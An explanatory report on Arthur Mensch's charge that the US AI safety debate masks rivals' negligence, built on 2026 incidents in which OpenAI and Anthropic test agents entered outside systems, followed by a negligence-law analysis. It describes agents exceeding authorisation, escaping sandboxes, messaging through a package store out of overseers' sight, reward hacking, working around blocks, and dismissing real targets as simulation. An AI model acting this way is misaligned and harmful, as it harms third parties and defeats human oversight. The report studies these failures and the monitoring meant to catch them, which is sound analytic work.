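# Arthur Mensch's claim that the US AI safety debate covers for negligence

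## What Mensch said and what prompted it

Arthur Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral, a Paris company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models and competes with larger American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In an interview on Tuesday 29 September 2026, he told Annette Weisbach of the American broadcaster CNBC that the US debate over AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026) reported the interview the next day in *'A cover for the negligence'*, for the technology news site The Next Web.

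Mensch spoke at the end of a month in which the heads of several American AI companies had asked their industry to slow down. They were worried about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and especially about AI agents built on them. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. A chatbot that goes wrong produces a bad answer, but an agent may enter somebody else's computer system, as several had done by September 2026.

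The remedy under discussion in the United States was a slowdown, or "pacing", in which developers would deliberately improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. Mistral has no plans to slow down.

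### Mensch and Mistral

Mensch is 34 and comes from Paris, according to Soufi's profile *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA* (2026). He has a doctorate in machine learning and functional magnetic resonance imaging, a way of recording brain activity. In 2023 he founded Mistral with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. All three had worked for Silicon Valley companies before returning to France, according to the introduction to his interview in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*. The French government holds an indirect stake in Mistral, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), and in November 2026 Mensch had to deny that the company was President Emmanuel Macron's personal project.

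One of two features of Mistral's business that bear on the remark is its open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through their own or partners' servers. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. It released its latest model for download on 29 October 2026, a month after the interview, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Publishing the weights gives customers more control because they can run the model on their own machines, but the developer loses some control because it cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor what they do unless the user allows it.

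The other feature is custom AI tools, which Mistral builds for individual companies and fits into their existing systems. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) describes Mistral more as a supplier to large companies and public administrations than as a maker of chatbots, with models that run on the clients' own infrastructure. Mensch had been promoting this arrangement for some time. In July he urged businesses to choose open models and warned that closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observed that this advice favored Mistral's own products. The same can be said of parts of the September interview, which took place three weeks after Mistral raised 3 billion euros from investors.

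### The interview

Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) contains the longest extract from CNBC's report. After making the charge of negligence, Mensch explained that agents are hard to manage because, when given a lot of tools, "they can go and do things that you do not expect".

A company that uses agents needs systems to contain them by limiting which networks, files and accounts they can reach. An agent asked to summarise sales figures, for example, may need to read one database, but it does not need access to the payroll or an open internet connection. The company also needs to monitor its agents, recording and checking what they do so that somebody notices and stops unwanted actions. "You need to have the right monitoring in place," Mensch told Weisbach, adding that Mistral gives such systems to the businesses it works with.

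His words on monitoring are a direct quotation, but CNBC paraphrased his call for containment and reported in its own words that Mistral had no plans to slow the development of its advanced models. There is little reason to doubt that this refusal to slow down is Mensch's own view. On 14 September he had used the social network X to advise companies not to slow the building of their own AI models and systems, and assured them that there would then be no apocalypse for them. He played down apocalyptic risks again in October, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Later that month he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, according to Constantin's *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (2026).

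In the interview, Mensch linked speed to independence. He said the lead of the top US AI developers was "not extremely large" and that Mistral was raising money for computing power "in order for us to own our own destiny". A company that believes it is about to catch up has an obvious reason to dislike a slowdown. Mensch may still be right about his rivals, but his company's interest is a reason to want evidence beyond his word.

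### Which competitors, and what negligence

In the published quotations from the interview, Mensch named no company and referred only to "some of our competitors". Journalists added the names OpenAI and Anthropic. Both appear in the headline of International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), but the article quotes only Mensch's vaguer phrase. CNBC wrote of "leading global" AI companies and mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic a few paragraphs later, when it compared their business with Mistral's. The French reports were more careful. Rakt (2026), in *Le grand coup de Mistral*, wrote only of certain competitors, and Developpez.com, a French site for programmers, referred only to large global companies in its headline, *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*.

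Still, the journalists' guess is fair. OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies whose agents had been in the news, and they led the calls for a slowdown. In June, Mensch had also accused American competitors of a "marketing of fear", and franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) identified the two companies as those whose wish for regulation he was attacking. Mensch does sometimes use names. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that he told a French commission of inquiry he did not want Anthropic's model Mythos scanning the French army's code. So he may have been vague in September on purpose, or Weisbach may not have pressed him. Either way, no company can answer a charge that does not identify it, and nobody can check whether Mensch would include Google, Meta or a Chinese developer.

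He named no incident either. International Business Times mentioned recent cases of models entering systems outside their intended environments, but its reporter supplied these as background. The most specific account comes from a statement that Mistral sent to the news agency AFP on 15 September, two weeks before Mensch's remarks. In it, the company complained that negligent deployment of AI agents had already had serious consequences in recent months, according to Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026). The statement named nobody, but based on it, Mensch probably meant carelessness with agents rather than, say, a failure to protect children who use chatbots.

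"The debate" is also imprecise, because taken literally it would include people who agree with Mensch. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had written to tech companies on X, "Stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, had warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. Neither was covering for OpenAI or Anthropic. Mensch must have meant the side that warns of severe danger and wants development to slow. That side included both company chiefs with shares to sell and a researcher who had just quit one of the companies.

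### The events before the interview

On 11 September, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) wrote in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had prompted talk of rogue AI. Three days later, Baba Aissa (2026) wrote in *« Dario a raison »* that almost the whole American AI industry was calling for a slowdown, and asked why it agreed so suddenly. The main events, all in 2026, were as follows.

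- July: Anthropic describes three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems.
- 26 August: METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, publishes its investigation of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task.
- September: an OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government website without permission, as Constantin reports.
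- Shortly before 12 September: the researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses AI labs of "gambling with our lives".
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay, which Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) dates to that Saturday.
- 14 September: Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies have backed the call; Mensch posts his advice against slowing down.
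- 15 September: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announce that they are working on a body to oversee AI risks; Mistral accuses unnamed companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position.
- 28 September: OpenAI cancels the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not meet the company's safety standards.
- 29 September: CNBC interviews Mensch.

The failures came before the calls for a slowdown. That order fits equally well whether the calls were a cover for the failures or came from people the failures had alarmed. Amodei gives the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so the dates don't show which explanation is right.

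### The claims to test

Mensch made several claims in a few sentences. Each can be true or false independently of the others, and they require different evidence.

*Some of Mistral's rivals were negligent.* Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, with harm as the result. An agent's break-in is not enough to establish it. It also matters what precautions the company took, whether it could have foreseen the trouble, what careful developers were doing at the time, and who was harmed. If, as Mensch observes, agents do things that nobody expects, a developer has some excuse for failing to foresee a particular action. But if every developer knows that agents behave like this, running one with powerful tools and weak limits is careless whatever it does. Mensch's charge relies on this second argument, which depends on what the companies knew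 before each incident.

*The safety debate covers for that negligence.* The word "cover" can describe a purpose or an effect. CNBC took it as a purpose, writing that Mensch had accused companies of using the debate as a cover-up. On that reading, executives talk about the future dangers of AI so that the public will overlook what their agents have already done. Showing this would require evidence of concealment, or at least of a motive and a pattern of distraction. On the milder reading, talk of catastrophe may draw attention away from ordinary security lapses even when everyone who takes part is sincere. Mensch's quoted words fit both readings. Either one has to account for the fact that Anthropic published its own July cases, and that Amodei mentioned both those cases and OpenAI's failure in the essay that asked for a slowdown.

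Mensch argues that the right response is containment and monitoring, without a slowdown. Few people on any side would dispute the need for containment and monitoring. Amodei wants better safeguards too, and his plan begins with outside evaluators who would work inside each AI company. He and Mensch disagree over whether such measures are enough while models keep improving at full speed. Mensch's position requires that the limits around an agent hold as the agent grows more capable, or that developers can strengthen them just as fast. Amodei doubts that they can, and asks for time for safety work to catch up.

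## The incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

Between April and July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered other organisations' computer systems. The companies were training or testing the models, not running them for customers, and in most cases they were testing how well the models could hack. In mid-July, Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown party, and OpenAI found that its own agents had carried it out. This led Anthropic to search its records, where it found three break-ins by Claude. OpenAI also searched its older records and found the entry into an Australian government website.

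Two things can go wrong in such work. The company may set up the test badly, for instance by leaving open an internet connection that it believes it has closed, or by failing to monitor the agent. Or the model may continue when it has good reason to recognise that a target is off limits. The company is responsible for both, but a bad set-up is easier to trace to carelessness, because staff can check a network connection before a test starts, whereas no developer can reliably train a model to respect every limit.

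### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Willison (2026) credits this set of 898 tasks to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions. Each task gives the model a reported flaw in a program. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and on a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it could not measure a model's ability to attack if the model refused to try.

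The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them request packages from a store on its own network, and the store could go online to fetch them. When OpenAI (2026) first announced the incident on 21 July, it called this environment "highly isolated". The agents got out by finding flaws in the package store that its developer, JFrog, had not known about, and using them to make the store contact other websites for them.

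According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package store on 12 May, asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some had used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but the people who later handled the security response did not understand what the messages meant.

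A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not have to stop, as OpenAI acknowledges in its longer technical report. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator rights over it, took it offline and closed some of the holes. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

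The agents then looked for the answers to the test. Several inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and on 10 July one found 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on 41 of its servers. They took full control of at least one machine, and went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They copied four private code repositories and some private test data, and collected credentials for other services, including the company's internal messaging platform. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a code change that never reached Hugging Face's product. Agents had also broken into an application that a customer was running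 on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been breached.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, contained it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had tried to defend itself with a leading US lab's model, but the model's safety restrictions hindered this, so it switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI began an investigation on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its own network, where agents had meanwhile taken over a research cluster. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them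 after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI deserves credit for the speed of that announcement, but it left out the observation in late May and the alert of 27 June, which both became public in August.

Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and close the two routes agents had used to run commands. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

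The models plainly behaved wrongly. OpenAI later read the reasoning they had written out as they worked. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but gave solving the task as a reason to continue. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A few agents refused to join in, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical". The agents that refused had access to much the same information as those that carried on, so their refusals count against the excuse that the others could not have known better.

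OpenAI traces this conduct partly to its own training. It uses the term reward hacking for a model's habit of earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. It then gave the model tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader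 made no such check.

The set-up also failed. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and ran it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its late-August monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That somewhat overstates what the monitoring could have done at the time, since OpenAI had spent the weeks in between improving its detection of this behaviour. A tool did raise an alert on 27 June, and people read it and understood a good part of it, but they let the run continue.

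OpenAI locked away the research model and removed the package store from the sandboxes. It is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation for risky work, and now requires reasoning to be monitored in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also paused part of the training of its upcoming models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

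### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which the model had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

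All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied the environment. Anthropic told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the configuration. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking through any barrier, and it got into the organisations' systems with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

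In the first case Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three cases. The model's reasoning shows that in all four runs it came to recognise the system as real but did not stop.

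In the second case, fictional instructions told new employees to install a software package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a harmful package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the account required an email address. It tried to get a phone number for the email address, and tried to find money to pay for the number, before it found a free email provider that would work. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code. The package sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to go further into the company's systems.

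Early in that run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was staged. When automated scanners began to install the package, it assumed that they were also part of the exercise.

In the third case, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It later found that the machine it had entered had no connection with the exercise, inferred that the target was real and stopped on its own.

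Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest dates from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach by 30 July had not detected the break-ins. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the first day of its review, had identified all three cases by the second, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It has not named the organisations, and the published account does not include their views. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) relied on the company's post for its description of the cases, so nearly everything known about them in July came from the developer whose conduct is in question. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an outside review with access to all the transcripts.

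Anthropic judges the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. That is clearly right about how Claude reached the internet, though it does Anthropic little credit as a defence. OpenAI's agents had to discover unknown flaws to get out, while Anthropic's used a connection that a check before the test should have revealed. Anthropic concedes this, listing checks of every internet path, live monitoring and a closer reading of the logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

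It is harder to blame the set-up for what Claude did once it was online. A model told that it is in a simulation has some reason to think a realistic company is fake, since good tests include realistic fakes. Anthropic's general explanation is that the model carried on after recognising a real system because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But in the first case, Anthropic reports this rationalisation in only two of the four runs and gives no reason for the other two.

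The newest of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic finds cautiously encouraging, though it warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. That warning is justified because each model faced a different exercise, and the evidence that the target was real may have been plainer in the third. Trouble also occurred outside Irregular's faulty configuration. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw agents based on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take unauthorised actions in its own evaluations, including creating fake online identities.

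Anthropic promised to monitor its test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside testing firms more rigorously. It also said that a simpler measure, instructions that clearly stated which systems were part of the exercise, might have been enough to keep Claude off the internet.

### Traces on other websites

In early September, journalists and independent researchers began to find traces of OpenAI's agents on sites the company had not disclosed. On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents had turned the wiki into a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported activity on a dozen more websites. Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one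 another with tasks. On text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which exposed a user's access key in a public log.

Most of this was a nuisance to the sites' owners, and much of it involved pages that were already public. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI pointed out that the industry has no clear standard for reporting odd behaviour that falls short of a security breach, and said the company was drawing up a disclosure framework. That is a reasonable answer about edits to a wiki, but it does not help with the Australian case, in which an agent ran commands on a government server.

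### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and publishes figures on Medicare spending through a website. An OpenAI agent got into this website on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin dated the entry to September, but that is when it became public.

Anthony Albanese explained in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to use the internet to research public spending on medicine. The agent therefore had OpenAI's permission to be online, but it should have been limited to what websites offer the public. It ran into repeated blocks and looked for ways around them. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned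 to the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November.

The agent found that it could make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials. Albanese also said there was no evidence that any individual had been affected.

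Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister while Albanese was in New York, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the system itself had not been compromised in any way. He was right about the data, which were aggregated statistics. His claim about the system is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own description, since an outsider who can run instructions on a server and write files to it has compromised that server, however little was on it. Albanese said, more carefully, that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network.

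Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed anything in June. The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI's security team to go back through billions of training and test runs, and the team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. It did not tell Services Australia about the June entry until 10 September, 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after the team had recorded it. It sent the notice to an email address where the public can report security flaws. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

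The Australian government also lost time. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time. He told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice were both unacceptable, and he set up a taskforce to examine what had happened. The government also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

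On the available evidence, this was mainly a failure of the agent's conduct. Nobody had told it to attack anything, and nobody had told it that the websites were part of a simulation, so it lacks the excuse that Claude had. When it met refusals, it worked around them to finish an ordinary piece of research. The set-up contributed too, because the model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models and nobody stopped it or reviewed the run for weeks. The portal also had a flaw, which is Services Australia's responsibility, but that flaw did not entitle the agent to enter. Neither Albanese's account nor the published passages of OpenAI's email describe what limits the researchers had given the agent, and without its instructions and reasoning it is hard to say how clearly it recognised that it was trespassing.

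In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September, the day before Mensch's interview, for access to more than one Australian government website. The company promised stronger safeguards and help with the country's cyber defences. Bot Mutiny counts four government systems that the model reached, but much less is known about the other three than about the Medicare portal.

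### The incidents compared

The table shows the number of days from an agent's entry into an outside system to the first public announcement. Anthropic has given only the month for the earliest of its cases, so that figure is a range.

| Date of entry (2026) | Developer | Boundary that failed | Who found it | Days to disclosure | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April; exact dates not public | Anthropic | Test network that Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed to be offline | Anthropic | 91 to 120 for the earliest case; not public for the others | Credentials and several hundred rows of data taken; harmful package ran on 15 systems; one web application entered. Victims' names not public |
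| 19 June (Australian time) | OpenAI | Access limits of the Medicare portal; the agent's own instructions not public | OpenAI | 97 (83 to the agency) | Internal files read and a test file written; no known access to personal data |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI | Sandbox without direct internet access | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 5 by Hugging Face, attacker unknown; 10 by OpenAI | Private code, test data and credentials taken; machines rebuilt; no sign of changes to public models or datasets |

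## Whether the incidents amount to negligence

In everyday speech, "negligent" means careless. On the public evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic were careless in at least some of the incidents, most clearly when OpenAI let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. Legal negligence requires more than carelessness, and the other requirements are harder to prove, mainly because the known damage was modest and was mostly lost time, money and privacy.

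### The everyday charge and the legal one

Negligence is part of the common law, which judges in countries such as the United States, England and Australia have built up case by case. Someone who has suffered a loss can sue the person whose carelessness caused it, but has to prove four elements.

- *Duty of care*: the defendant had a legal obligation to be careful towards people in the claimant's position, as a driver has towards other road users.
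- *Breach*: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances.
- *Causation*: the loss would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of result.
- *Damage*: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

A driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing is negligent in the everyday sense, but nobody can sue because nobody was hurt. Mensch's words support only a charge of everyday negligence. He named no victim and no loss, and International Business Times took him to mean failures in how companies develop and deploy powerful systems. It would be unfair to make him prove all four elements of legal negligence, but he does need to prove the second, breach, because his competitors were negligent even in the everyday sense only if they failed to do something a careful developer would have done.

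### The Hand formula

American lawyers often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sunk with its cargo of flour, while the man who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

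B < P × L

Hand concluded that in a harbour so crowded the owner should have kept someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

Suppose a $200,000 isolation system would prevent an AI agent from causing a $50 million loss. If the probability of that loss is 1%, the expected loss is $500,000, and a company that doesn't install the system is negligent. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $50,000, and the company may leave the system out. The threshold for negligence is 0.4%, so a fairly small error in estimating the probability, P, can change the outcome.

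For agents, P is very hard to estimate. Barges change little from year to year, but developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may do something that no earlier one did. The insurance journalist Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, says models' unpredictable failures challenge the law's usual tests of foreseeability and causation. P also depends on whether one counts a single test run or all the runs that a precaution would protect. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs come to about one in 23,500, which looks negligible for a single run. But one check of the network can protect thousands of runs, so P should be the probability of at least one break-in among all of them. Nobody had even the per-run figure until Anthropic went through its records in July.

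Estimates of L vary even more widely. The loss in July was roughly the cost of repairing some servers, but the same agents might have broken into something more important. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI developers, cites Anthropic's warning to investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be more than the whole insurance industry can underwrite. If L is that large, even a tiny P would justify almost any precaution, including stopping the work altogether, but the formula justifies much less if L is Hugging Face's repair bill. Hand conceded two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, that the burden of care was the only one of his three quantities that anyone could ever measure, and that often even the burden couldn't be measured.

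The formula is still useful when B is so small that rough guesses about P and L are enough. In two of the incidents, B is nearly that small.

### Whether the companies took reasonable care

Mistral's statement of 15 September complained of serious consequences in recent months, which implied that the danger had been visible for some time. But everyone knew about Hugging Face by then, and the danger may not have been obvious in June. OpenAI's own records are better evidence. They show that its staff had a first warning in late May and a clearer one on 27 June. From that day the probability of harm, P, was no longer a guess, because the agents had already gone where they were not supposed to. The burden of preventing it, B, was that of pausing a test. OpenAI could not have known that the agents would pick Hugging Face, but the law usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable,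 and a break-in is a foreseeable result of losing track of agents told to hack.

The staff who read the alert did consider whether to stop, which counts in OpenAI's favour. Agents probing a network during a hacking test may look much like agents doing what the test requires, and a reasonable person can mistake one for the other. That excuse is weaker for OpenAI's decision to restart its cyber tests on 7 July with only some of the holes closed.

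California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, puts the case against OpenAI more strongly. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it broke its own internal policies. These are an opponent's allegations, but the one about internal policies would be damaging if Bonta proved it, because a company that writes a precaution into its own rules has already judged it worth taking.

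Anthropic had no comparable warning, but the precaution it missed was even easier to take. It told Claude that the test machines had no internet access without making sure that this was true. It had relied on a specialist contractor, Irregular, so the two companies may share the blame.

The Medicare case is the least clear of the three. OpenAI had allowed the agent online for ordinary research, while the trouble in late May had come from agents it had asked to attack software. It is debatable whether a careful company would have watched a research assistant as closely as those agents. OpenAI's 83-day delay in telling Services Australia is much harder to defend, but it is not known to have caused any loss.

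### What other developers were doing

Courts also consider custom, the precautions usual in an industry, and in this case those seem to have been weak. METR and similar nonprofits have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI also compared itself with the rest of the industry when it responded to Bonta's suit, saying that he appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

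That reply may be accurate, but it is a weak defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also decided by Hand, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held the owners of these two liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but did not apply this precaution to the agents in its hacking tests.

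Some writers doubt that the industry has a standard for courts to apply. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to define. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks the norms of AI development are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence). Weil (2025) describes and disputes this view in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's point has force for difficult matters, such as how to train a model to respect limits, but little force for checking whether a cable or a setting connects a test machine to the internet.

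### The companies' best defence

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that tests exist to find such failures, and that they disclosed the ones they found. OpenAI had to switch off its filters to run such tests, and a developer that never ran them would be selling models without knowing what they could do. Anthropic searched for break-ins and published those it found. The victims it reached had not noticed them.

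This is a good argument for running the tests, but it does not excuse running them behind a boundary that nobody had checked, or continuing after the boundary failed. Removing a model's filters makes an attack more likely, so a reasonable company would tighten the isolation and monitoring around that model.

Disclosing a breach is to the companies' credit, but it doesn't undo the breach. If Bonta is right, OpenAI's disclosure was also incomplete. He alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the other incidents may have been trivial, and it is hard to say how serious the gap is without knowing what they were.

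The safeguards OpenAI added in August should not count heavily against it either. American courts generally refuse to treat later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them.

### Causation and damage

Causation is fairly easy to show for Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped its cyber tests after 27 June and not resumed them until it had secured the network, the attack of 11 to 13 July would almost certainly not have happened. In California, OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that the agents chose the target themselves. Lotz (2026) points out in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 rules out the defence that the AI acted on its own. Some victims had weak passwords or flawed software, which in most American states would reduce their compensation but not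 defeat their claims.

The incidents caused real but limited harm. Hugging Face had to clean up its systems and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, Xinhua reports. OpenAI has admitted that its agents also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. In late July, Porcaro (2026) called the data compromise reported up to then "fairly benign" in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, but he wrote before Anthropic's cases and the Medicare entry became public. None of the incidents is known to have caused physical injury.

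### Whether developers owe a duty of care

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, so courts often refuse compensation for purely economic loss, such as staff time spent cleaning up. Hugging Face could argue that taking over a server amounts to property damage, but it could not be sure of winning.

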